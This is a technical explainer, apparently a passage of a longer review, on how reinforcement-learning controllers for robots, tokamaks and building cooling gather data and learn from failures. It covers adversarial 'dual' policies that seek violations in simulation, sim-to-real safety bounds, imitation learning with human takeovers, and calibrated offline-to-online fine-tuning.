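where $N$ is the number of steps until the first constraint violation when policy $\pi$ starts from state $x$. With their discount factor of 0.97, a violation ten steps away gives a value of 0.74, a violation 100 steps away gives 0.05, and a state from which the policy never violates a limit gives 0. In practice the learner treats any value up to 0.1 as safe, which corresponds to a violation about 76 steps away.

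An error in this function changes the policy's objective, which is to maximise reward in states the function marks as safe and to escape danger in all others. If the function wrongly marks a dangerous state as safe, the policy maximises reward there instead of escaping.

Yang and colleagues consider the simplest way to estimate the function, which is to run the policy $K$ times from the same state and average the results. For states from which a violation is certain to come eventually, they prove that

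$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F - F}{F}\right| \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}}$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$, both of which must be finite. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu_N$ rises and the second term grows. A second theorem shows that $\sigma_N$ doesn't fall, and usually rises, in states far from a violation. The reason is that a policy which often moves away from the limit before reaching it takes a less predictable route.

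For example, in a random walk that starts ten steps from the limit, a reckless policy might move towards the limit 90% of the time and a more careful one 60% of the time. The figures below assume 100 runs and a discount factor of 0.97.

| | Reckless policy | More careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to violation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of steps | 2.7 | 35 |
| Upper bound on relative error | 1.8% | 520% |
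| Actual relative error (standard deviation) | 0.8% | 6.1% |

As the policy gets safer, the error grows by a factor of eight, while the bound grows almost 300-fold. The theorem limits how large the error can be, so a looser bound doesn't prove that the error has increased. The second term of the bound doesn't shrink as the learner makes more runs, even though the average of those runs converges to the right answer.

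The second theorem also makes a restrictive assumption, that at every step both policies are at least as likely to move towards the violation as away from it. This excludes the policies that designers most want, which usually steer away from danger. The theorem also assumes that the distance to the limit can't jump, and that the time taken by the first stage of the approach is only weakly correlated with the time taken by the rest.

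The paradox is still plausible for those policies, for the simpler reason that the data may contain no violations. If the walker moves towards the limit only 40% of the time, it has a 1.7% chance of ever reaching it. A set of 100 runs would contain no violation about one time in six, and in those cases the estimated danger would be zero.

### A second policy that looks for trouble

To restore the missing data, Yang and colleagues train a second policy, the dual policy, whose goal is to violate the constraints. They call the method feasible dual policy iteration. Each round works as follows:

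1. The main policy collects a sample.
2. If the main policy's recent actions have looked safe more than 95% of the time, the dual policy collects the next sample. Otherwise the main policy collects that one too, so the total amount of data stays the same.
3. The learner updates both policies and their feasibility functions from a shared replay buffer, giving each sample a weight that corrects for which policy collected it.

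To compute the weight, the method divides each action's probability under one policy by its probability under the other, then multiplies these ratios over every step so far in the episode. If the main policy is half as likely as the dual policy to choose each action, a sample ten steps into the episode gets a weight of about 0.001 and hardly affects the main policy's training. The method therefore limits the KL divergence between the two policies. This limit also keeps the dual policy near the situations that the main policy meets. In the navigation tasks, for example, the dual policy follows a similar route but cuts through the hazards that the main policy steers around.

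The researchers tested the method on 14 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds each. In some tasks a small robot had to navigate around hazards, and in others a walking, running or swimming robot had to stay below a speed limit. The table compares the algorithm with and without a dual policy on the six tasks for which the researchers give exact figures. "Violations" is the average number of steps per episode on which the main policy broke a limit during the last 10% of training.

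| Task | Violations without dual policy | Violations with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |

Averaged over all 14 tasks, the method had the fewest violations among the nine algorithms in the main comparison, and a return almost equal to the highest. On PointPush, an algorithm that subtracts a penalty for each violation had slightly fewer (0.38), but results on that task varied so much between seeds that the differences mean little.

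The measurements also support the proposed explanation. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer on nearly every task. With it, their share was about ten times higher on most tasks. The feasibility function was also more accurate with the dual policy on the four tasks where the researchers checked. But the dual policy adds both violations and more varied behaviour, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

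Collecting more violations can make the main policy less safe. On eight of the tasks, the researchers varied the safety level at which the dual policy becomes active. Lowering it from 95% to 90% reduced the main policy's violations slightly, but lowering it to 50% increased them more than sixfold. Doubling the limit on the KL divergence, which let the two policies differ more, raised violations twentyfold, mostly because of one task in which a simulated car pushes an object.

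### Where a learner can afford to fail on purpose

Yang and colleagues designed their method for simulators, where violations do no damage and only the finished policy has to be safe. They don't recommend it for learning on a real machine, where every policy used during training has to be safe too. For that case, they mention the option of allowing violations in a model of the machine but not on the machine itself.

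However, failures in a model only teach the learner the model's limits, which may differ from the real system's. If a simulated tank drains faster than the real one, the learner can have thousands of examples of overflow and still misjudge when the real tank will overflow.

On real equipment, deliberately violating a limit makes sense mainly when the limit is conservative. For a tank with a 10 cm rim, an engineer could set the training limit at 9 cm and let the controller cross it on purpose to measure how far the water overshoots without spilling any. This doesn't work for collisions, which may have no harmless version to learn from.

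Adaptive control requires much gentler probing than finding a safety limit usually does. In the two-parameter example, tiny variations near the target are enough, because the same two parameters describe the system everywhere. A safety limit usually affects the system's behavior only nearby, so small movements far from the limit don't reveal where it is.

### Old failures or new ones

Another option is to keep the data from failures early in training, when the policy was bad and violations were common. This causes no further damage and is sometimes enough. If the two-parameter controller had once used $u=-2x$ and kept that data, it would also have the equation $a-2b=-0.8$. Together with $a-b=0.2$, this gives the correct values, $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, without any probing or burst.

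Old data can mislead the controller if the system has changed. Suppose wear reduces $b$ from 1 to 0.8. The new data gives $a-b=0.4$. Combining this with the old equation gives $b=1.2$, so the controller estimates that its actions have become stronger, although wear has weakened them. Fresh probing would avoid this mistake.

Old failures also become a smaller share of the buffer as new data accumulates. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the buffer was large enough to hold the whole run of two million steps, so the learner never discarded a failure. If the first 100,000 steps had contained 10,000 violations and the rest none, violations would have made up only 0.5% of the buffer by the end, or about one sample in a training batch of 256.

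The learner can counter this by drawing old failures more often than their share of the buffer. Yang and colleagues argue that such reweighting helps little when failures are rare, but they didn't include it in their comparison. Reweighting also can't add examples that the buffer lacks. Early failures come from an unskilled policy, and a skilled policy may fail in other ways, such as by taking a corner at a speed the early policy never reached. The dual policy produces failures close to what the current policy does.

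On a real machine, it makes sense to keep and reweight data from old failures first, since reusing it does no further damage. New failures are worth the damage when the machine has changed or the policy has moved into situations that the old data doesn't cover. A safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out, makes it harder to judge whether new failures are needed, because it prevents the failures that would show that the policy's estimates are wrong.

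## Choosing where the learner gathers data, and what failures cost there

A learner will make mistakes while it trains, but the people training it can often choose where it makes them. Mistakes usually do the least harm in a simulator. A test rig uses real hardware but makes failure less harmful, for example by supporting a walking robot so that it can't hit the floor. The learner can also train on the real system, with or without limits on its actions. Training without limits suits equipment like the laboratory water tanks, where the worst mistake spills some water.

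Projects often combine these options. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes starting in a simulator and then testing with real hardware. The policy next runs in shadow mode, calculating actions from live sensor readings while the existing controller stays in charge. Finally, it takes over a small, non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode is safe, but it reveals little about the effects the policy's actions would have, because the plant doesn't carry them out.

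### What a failed policy costs

Fusion researchers keep unusually detailed records of control failures. Their main machine, the tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped vessel. In a disruption, the plasma loses its energy to the walls within milliseconds. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports disruptions in 95 of 251 discharges (runs) on EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. In 77% of these disruptions, the cause was the plasma moving up or down out of position. On the European tokamak JET, better operating methods cut the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%.

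Failures can do more damage in larger machines. In ITER, a reactor under construction in France, a vertical movement of this kind could put 60 megajoules, the energy in nearly two litres of petrol, on each square metre of wall in 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, according to *Investigation of the effects of transient heat loads on plasma-facing materials* (2025). *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) warns of permanent damage to walls and magnets, and cites an economic analysis in which even moderate disruption rates threaten the commercial viability of fusion power.

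A fall can break a humanoid robot's hardware. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system that predicts falls and tries to limit the damage, and tests it on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

Even harmless failures take up people's time. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* that when a real robot arm is being trained, someone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded and put the objects back, unless the team builds automatic systems for both. Many methods also need a person to step in during attempts. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that recording human demonstrations for a robot to learn from also takes time, usually occupying both a robot and an operator.

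Training also takes the machine away from other work. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested their controllers on the American tokamak DIII-D at the end of discharges to avoid disturbing other experiments. A robot that falls or swings an arm unexpectedly can also injure people, so they have to stand clear while it learns, which makes every manual reset slower.

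### A budget for one million steps

Suppose a walking robot makes 20 decisions per second, and each decision counts as one step. One million steps then take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and ends in a fall, the robot falls 1,000 times. If it takes two minutes to lift, check and restart the robot after each fall, the resets add another 33 hours. If one fall in 100 breaks something, the team also has to make ten repairs.

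This is optimistic for an untrained policy, which may fall after only 100 steps. At that rate, it would fall 10,000 times while collecting the same amount of data. A collapse later in training would add more falls.

In simulation, 4,096 copies of the robot can run at once. Collecting a million steps then requires only 244 steps from each copy, or about 12 seconds of simulated time, though the actual wait depends on how fast the simulator runs. Because 244 steps is less than a quarter of a 1,000-step episode, the copies have to start from varied points for the data to cover later parts of the task. Alternatively, every copy can finish a whole episode in 50 seconds of simulated time, which produces about four million steps.

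These savings matter most for on-policy methods such as PPO, which discard each batch of data after one round of updates. If PPO needs ten million steps, a single robot has to run for almost six days and falls at least 10,000 times, while the simulated copies need about two minutes of simulated time. Off-policy learners reuse old steps, so they suit real hardware better.

Some simulators are too slow to produce plentiful data. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained entirely in simulation, but chose an algorithm with a replay buffer, which reuses past data, because simulating a plasma takes so much computation.

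### Tokamak controllers trained in simulation

Degrave and colleagues trained policies to control TCV, a Swiss tokamak, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. During training, the simulation stopped with a large penalty whenever the policy exceeded an operating limit or entered conditions the simulator represents poorly. The researchers also varied the properties of the plasma between episodes and imitated the delays and noise of the real sensors, so the policy couldn't rely on one exact version of the physics.

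On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. With its parameters fixed, the policy then produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

Degrave and colleagues also discuss training on data from the real machine. For a new plasma shape, little or no such data exists, and collecting it requires a policy that can already produce the shape. In a simulator, a policy can fail any number of times while it learns to produce the shape.

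Other groups have followed. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists work on using reinforcement learning for magnetic control for five tokamaks, some of it only in simulation. The table compares three projects that ran on real machines, all with frozen policies.

| | TCV | DIII-D | EXL-50U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Shape, position and current | Shape and position | Height only |
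| Algorithm | MPO (off-policy) | SAC (off-policy) | PPO (on-policy) |
| Simulated training | 5,000 copies, usually for 1–3 days | About 500,000 steps on 50 copies, in under a day | 100,000 steps |
| Time in control (example) | 0.9 s | 3 s | 0.2 s |
| Typical error on the machine | 0.75 cm in shape | Under 1.2 cm in shape | 0.1–0.5 cm in height |

On EXL-50U, the policy was about as accurate as the conventional controller had been just before the handover, and it used less voltage in all seven discharges that Xing and colleagues compared. Neural networks can also be trained for this job without reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with an alternative method.

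Simulation also allows far more testing than a real machine does. Adishchev and colleagues ran a new policy on 1,024 simulated scenarios. The policy kept the plasma in the intended configuration until the end in 58% of them, and most failures involved high plasma currents. The same test on a real tokamak would have produced about 430 failed discharges.

### Simulator errors reappear on the machine

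The usefulness of a test in simulation depends on the accuracy of the simulator. Subbotin and colleagues' earlier controllers trained on a simulated plasma that cooled during each episode. On the real machine, their errors grew when the plasma received more heating, and in one discharge its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. For later controllers, the researchers held the temperature and density profiles constant within each episode and varied them between episodes. With these controllers, changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position. The two sets of controllers also trained on different reference discharges, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a detail of the simulator affected control on the hardware.

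The later controllers still misplaced one feature of the plasma's boundary by about 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mostly to differences between the simulated and real plasmas.

Xing and colleagues checked their simulator against recordings before training the policy. To match two real discharges, they had to multiply the simulated height signal by 2.6 and 2.3 and add noise. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in one discharge tended to go out of bounds under a conventional controller that had kept the real plasma within them. They later trained the policy on a model of that discharge. Replaying a known controller this way takes little effort and can expose a bad simulator before learning starts.

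### Training in many generated worlds

A policy can also depend too heavily on the particular scenes in its simulator. Choi and colleagues addressed this by generating 100 different scenes for a robot arm. A language model turned instructions such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into layouts, and a generator built the objects and backgrounds in 3D. An automated check discarded physically implausible scenes.

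The policy takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It started by imitating human demonstrations, then trained for five days on eight graphics processors with a variant of PPO. Its success rate across the generated scenes rose from 9.7% to 79.8%.

Policies that trained on more scenes did worse on those scenes but better on new ones:

| Training scenes | Success on training scenes | Success on 50 unseen scenes |
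|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

All the policies trained with the same amount of compute, so those with more scenes practiced less on each one. That explains at least part of the fall in the middle column.

The researchers then froze the policy that had trained on all 100 scenes and tested it on a real arm. It succeeded in 75% of 120 attempts, compared with 21.7% for the original imitation policy. Execution failures, such as dropping an object, fell from 66.7% to 18.3% of attempts.

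This is good evidence that training in generated worlds can help on real hardware. It is weaker evidence that the variety of scenes caused the improvement, because the researchers tested only the 100-scene policy on the real arm. The scenes differed mainly in their objects and backgrounds, and the task was always to pick something up and place it on something else. Adding scenes doesn't correct a simulator that gets friction or contact wrong. Some robots that train on real hardware succeed more than 90% of the time, though usually with a narrow set of objects in one place.

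### A safe policy can become unsafe in the transfer

Simulator errors can be especially serious for safety, because a policy that always stays within its limits in a simplified model may cross them on the real system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) works out how much safety such a policy can lose.

Their example is a drone with four rotors. In the simplified model, the drone tilts instantly to whatever angle the policy requests. On the full system, a low-level controller needs time to tilt it. The probability that the drone stays in its safe region for the whole flight is then at least

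$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted risk in the simplified model, and $e_0$ is the initial gap between the requested and actual tilt. At each step, a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap remains, and a change in the request adds to it in proportion to $\beta$. $D$ is the total change in the requests over the flight, and $L$ describes how strongly the gap affects the drone's movement.

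Suppose $\delta=0.01$, $L=0.01$, $e_0=0$, $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$. If half the gap remains after each step, the drone is safe with probability at least 94%. If 90% remains, the guarantee drops to 74%. A faster low-level controller or a policy that makes smoother requests therefore gives a better guarantee.

The true probability may be much higher than the bound. On a long flight with many changes of direction, $D$ can grow so large that the formula gives no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the simplified model is exact once the drone reaches the requested tilt, so it doesn't cover unmodelled wind or a wrong estimate of the drone's weight.

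### Learning on the real system within limits

Simulation makes less sense when a good simulator costs more than the learner's mistakes. Cooling a building is a plausible example, because every building needs its own model and letting a room get slightly too warm for a while usually does little harm.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learning controller on the cooling plants of two real sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The controller started with data from earlier control of the buildings and retrained every day on everything collected so far. It made one decision every five minutes, so a month provided only about 10,000 examples, and a million steps would take nine and a half years.

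For each decision, the system worked as follows:

1. It sampled 100,000 possible actions within fixed limits.
2. A group of neural networks predicted each action's energy use and whether it would break any of 24 operating limits.
3. The system discarded actions that seemed likely to break a limit, with a larger safety margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose an action with low predicted energy use, and occasionally a more uncertain one to gather new information.

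The building's management system could still change an unsafe action. Energy use was about 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other than under the plants' existing control rules.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in a working data centre with a policy trained on stored data. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) observes that published deployments generally lag behind the algorithms.

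In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) tried simulation first and gave it up. Their simulator, built from a hotel's records, predicted the effect of an action from the seven most similar past situations. In those records, cooling valves were often open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them in response to the heat. For some units, the simulator therefore linked open valves with hot rooms. For most units, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature. A policy trained from scratch also reached situations that the records didn't cover.

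Their replacement has no simulator. It learns every night from the hotel's recorded data, and a fixed rule prevents any valve from moving more than 10 percentage points in five minutes. So far it has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units. The old controller still produces all the data, so nobody has yet tested how the system performs with data from its own actions.

A humanoid needs more protection during training than a cooling valve does. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot as a teacher, which protects the humanoid as it learns on real hardware, detects failures and resets it automatically. This removes much of the manual work from the budget above. The rig can't carry larger humanoids, and engineers still have to design the training programme for each task.

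### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Freezing a policy breaks the feedback between its actions and its training data. A frozen policy can perform badly, but its mistakes can't lead to worse updates. But it also can't learn to correct for the simulator's errors or adapt when the system changes.

This happened in one of the EXL-50U discharges. For the first 100 milliseconds after the handover, the policy held the plasma close to the target height. Then the plasma current began to fall, and conditions no longer matched those in training. Over the next 100 milliseconds, the plasma drifted from the target and oscillated more and more, until the policy's time in control ended.

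Xing and colleagues tested a partial remedy that requires no further learning on the machine. They added an integral term, a standard tool in control engineering that builds up while an error persists. In simulation, on a discharge the policy hadn't trained on, this cut a time-weighted measure of the error by 78% but used about a quarter more voltage. The integral term can correct a steady offset, but they expect the falling current to need a stronger remedy.

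Ali and colleagues classify the cooling system of Luo and colleagues as frozen with periodic updates, while Luo and colleagues emphasise that it retrained daily. Both descriptions fit if each day's policy stayed fixed until the next one replaced it. In that case, the learner could adapt to the building, but a bad update couldn't immediately trigger another.

Luo and colleagues also alternated daily between the learned policy and the existing rules to compare the two controllers fairly. This may also have made training more stable, because on days when the existing rules ran, the new data came from a controller that bad updates couldn't affect.

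## Starting from demonstrations or stored data

A controller that learns on real equipment usually starts from a policy that imitates human demonstrations, or from one trained on data that another controller collected. This avoids the worst early failures of starting from random behaviour and gives the learner some successes to learn from. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared starting from scratch with starting from stored data on 11 simulated tasks, such as opening a door with a robot hand, that give a reward only for completing the task or part of it. The off-policy algorithm SAC, starting from scratch, finished with an average score of 4 out of 100, while the best method that started from stored data reached 90.

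But old data covers only the situations that the demonstrators or the earlier controller got into. The new policy soon gets into others.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic worst case for imitation described earlier. If each step costs between 0 and 1, an imitator with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can cost up to $T^2\epsilon$ more than the expert over $T$ steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, this bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because 100 steps can't cost more than 100.

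An imitator with a low error rate can still get a whole run wrong. A 1% error rate over 100 steps means one mistake per run on average. If that mistake always comes at the first step and the imitator never recovers, all 100 steps go wrong, whereas the same mistake at the last step would affect only that step.

More expert data doesn't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., their imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

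The problem can be worse for robots, whose actions are usually continuous quantities such as joint speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for imitators of a fairly simple form, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system and the expert are both smooth and stable. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

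*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that, when actions are discrete, changing the training loss can be enough to remove the harm caused by long tasks, without any new data. The paper notes that this approach suits continuous control poorly.

### Expert labels for the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which uses self-generated data:

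1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner's policy runs and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The learner adds the labelled states to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and returns to step 2.

A bad policy can still lead to unhelpful states, but the labels stay correct because they come from the expert.

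The corresponding bound, leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the error rate, is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most about $u$. If the expert can recover within a step or two, this bound is of order 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation. If the mistake is irreversible, like dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than plain imitation's.

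The two error rates also measure different things. In DAgger's bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected during training. Those states include awkward ones that the expert would never have reached, so 1% may be harder to achieve. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the kart track.

### Human takeovers

People can't easily specify the right joint movements for every camera frame, so a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a person watch the robot and take control when it gets into trouble. The person's corrections become training data.

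*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured how much training on takeovers improves a policy's success rate. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) attributes the work to Tsinghua University and the companies Infinigence AI and AgiBot. Their two-armed robots learned five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average, and training on takeovers raised this to 81.0%.

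Training on human takeovers from a single robot sometimes made the policy worse than it had been after the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped, but the gains levelled off on two tasks, and performance eventually declined on a third, assembling a stool. This may be because people couldn't supervise so many robots properly.

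HIL-SERL, published in 2025, combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning. It learned from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. It built on RLPD, an off-policy method that draws half of each training batch from stored data and half from new data. Several 2026 systems try to avoid takeovers, because each takeover needs a skilled operator watching at the right moment.

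### Why performance drops when the learner's own data takes over

Stored data can also train a critic, a method known as offline reinforcement learning. The critic must rate actions that don't appear in the data. If it rates them too highly, the policy chooses them, and no new data corrects the error. Many offline methods therefore make the critic pessimistic by giving low values to unfamiliar actions. This works well while the data is fixed, but it can make performance drop when the policy starts to collect its own data.

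Suppose a good action has a true return of 8, but the pessimistic critic values it at 2. It values a mediocre action at 1, so the policy picks the good one. Exploration noise then makes the learner try the mediocre action, which returns 5. If each update moves an estimate halfway towards the observed return, the values change as follows:

| | Value of good action | Value of mediocre action | Policy prefers |
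|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning online | 2 | 1 | Good |
| After one mediocre attempt | 2 | 3 | Mediocre |
| After three mediocre attempts | 2 | 4.5 | Mediocre |
| After one more good attempt | 5 | 4.5 | Good |

The policy switches to the worse action because the critic has corrected only one of the two values. One more attempt at the good action is enough to reverse the switch, but the policy now rarely takes that action. If it does so with a probability of 1 in 20, it makes 19 attempts at the worse action first, on average, each with a return 3 lower than the good action would give.

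Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern with CQL, a widely used pessimistic method. When a simulated robot arm began to learn from its own attempts, the critic's values jumped and the arm's success rate fell. Performance recovered as the values reached a realistic scale. On another task, turning a pen in a robot hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and was still 13 at the end of training.

### Calibrating the critic

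Cal-QL, the method that Nakamoto and colleagues propose, puts a floor under the pessimism. Alongside the usual critic error, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's value for action $a$ in state $s$, $D$ is the stored data, and $V^\mu(s)$ is the average return from that state under whoever collected the data. The first term lowers the values of actions the policy would choose, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. CQL uses the same expression without the maximum. In Cal-QL, once a value falls below $V^\mu(s)$, the first term stops pushing it down.

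If the stored data in the example had an average return of 6, calibration would keep the good action's value near 6 or above, and the mediocre return of 5 would no longer look better. Calibration mainly prevents switches to actions worse than the average in the stored data, so an action that returned 7 could still displace the good one, whose true return is 8.

The table shows average scores over the 11 simulated tasks, before and after the learner collected its own data.

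| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then ordinary SAC | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL throughout | 44 | 90 |
| SAC from scratch, with the stored data in its buffer | – | 23 |

Cal-QL helped most when the stored data was narrow. On a maze task where the data came from a single route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL avoided the drop. The two methods performed about equally on more varied data.

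### Keeping old data, or warming up first

In these experiments, Cal-QL continued to train on a mixture of old and new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested fine-tuning without the old data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method, IQL, fell to almost zero and didn't recover. Cal-QL also dropped and then recovered, but it struggled to improve on its starting performance, so calibration alone is not always enough.

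The researchers then varied the share of old data in each batch from 0% to 25%. With less old data, the critic's error on the old situations grew, while its error on new data stayed small. An engineer who monitored the critic only on recent data would have missed the problem.

They trace the fall to the critic's updates. The policy's first attempts lead to states slightly outside the stored data, where a pessimistic critic gives very low values. Each update uses the critic's value for the next state and action, so these low values spread back to earlier ones. By the time the critic recovers, the policy has lost much of what it learned.

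Keeping the old data prevents the worst of this, but Zhou and colleagues found that it slows later learning. Part of their evidence is that Cal-QL with old data learned more slowly than RLPD. But RLPD also uses old data in every batch, so this comparison suggests that the slowdown comes more from Cal-QL's continued pessimism than from the old data.

Their alternative is a warm-up, in which the learner first runs the pre-trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then discards the old data and continues with a fast version of SAC that has no built-in pessimism. In the example above, a warm-up would give the critic several returns of 8 for the good action before the policy could change. On three simulated tasks, leaving out the warm-up made results worse or much more erratic. With a warm-up, performance still dipped at the start but recovered quickly.

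In one test, a real robot arm had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and in all 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning. SERL, a system based on RLPD, started from scratch with the same stored data and still failed every trial after 50 minutes. This was only one task, and the stored data came from an earlier learning run, so it included a learner's mistakes. Clean human demonstrations might have given a weaker start.

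### Correcting a frozen base policy

Newer robot policies often start from a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Such a model can also get worse when it learns from its own attempts. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 29 minutes of robot time each to improve a policy that moves a cable from one router to another. The starting policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. After training with EXPO-FT, which updates the whole model, it succeeded in only 4 and sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before. With so few trials, chance may explain part of the drop, and Su and colleagues ran EXPO-FT without the human takeovers it normally uses.

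The PARTS method never changes the large model. It trains small networks that add a limited correction to the model's actions, and uses them only in the parts of the task that usually fail. When the robot picks up LEGO bricks, for example, the correction can change only how far the gripper opens. The rest of the task stays as reliable as before because the learner can't alter it.

Practising one stage at a time also produces more informative data. If a task has three stages that each succeed half the time, a full attempt succeeds about 12% of the time, so a learner rewarded only at the end has few successes to learn from. When it practises a single stage, it earns a reward in half its attempts, and each attempt takes seconds.

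With PARTS, the cable policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Two other methods that leave the large model frozen reached 13 and 14. On the LEGO task, 17 minutes of practice raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82%. The success rate for putting two earbuds into their case quadrupled, but only from about 10% to 40%, judging by the averages in the paper.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, add a further safeguard in their system, FIND. It applies a correction only if the critic values the corrected action more highly than the original one by a set margin:

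$$Q(s,\,a_{\text{base}}+\Delta a)-Q(s,\,a_{\text{base}})>\delta$$

Otherwise the robot carries out the original action. The robot improved clearly less without this check, although the check can only be as good as the critic.

FIND also chooses what to practise. Its eight tasks form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene and judges each attempt from images taken before and after. The system favours tasks with a low success rate over the last 20 attempts. A task that succeeds 40% of the time gets six times as much practice as one that succeeds 90% of the time, if both are possible. Even reliable tasks get a minimum share of practice, so the system can detect any decline in performance.

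### Keeping the data but restarting the policy

Another way to limit the damage from a bad period of learning is to discard the parameters and keep the data. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence did this with its robot model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, starting every round of reinforcement learning from the same base model. A bad round could still add poor data, but its damaged parameters didn't carry over to the next round.

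Larchenko did something similar less systematically for a garment-folding competition. Four times, he went back to a policy from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including data from the newer policies. He found that this reliably got the policy improving again when it was stuck. His entry won the simulation round against 61 other teams and came second on real robots, but he made few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the restarts helped.

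Su and colleagues tested this more directly. Between periods of practice on the earbud task, they trained new correction networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones. Leaving out this step lowered the success rate. One reason is that each practice attempt began from almost the same position, so the networks could adapt to that position and fail from the more varied ones that arise in a full run. Retraining on attempts from many different starting positions reduces this problem.

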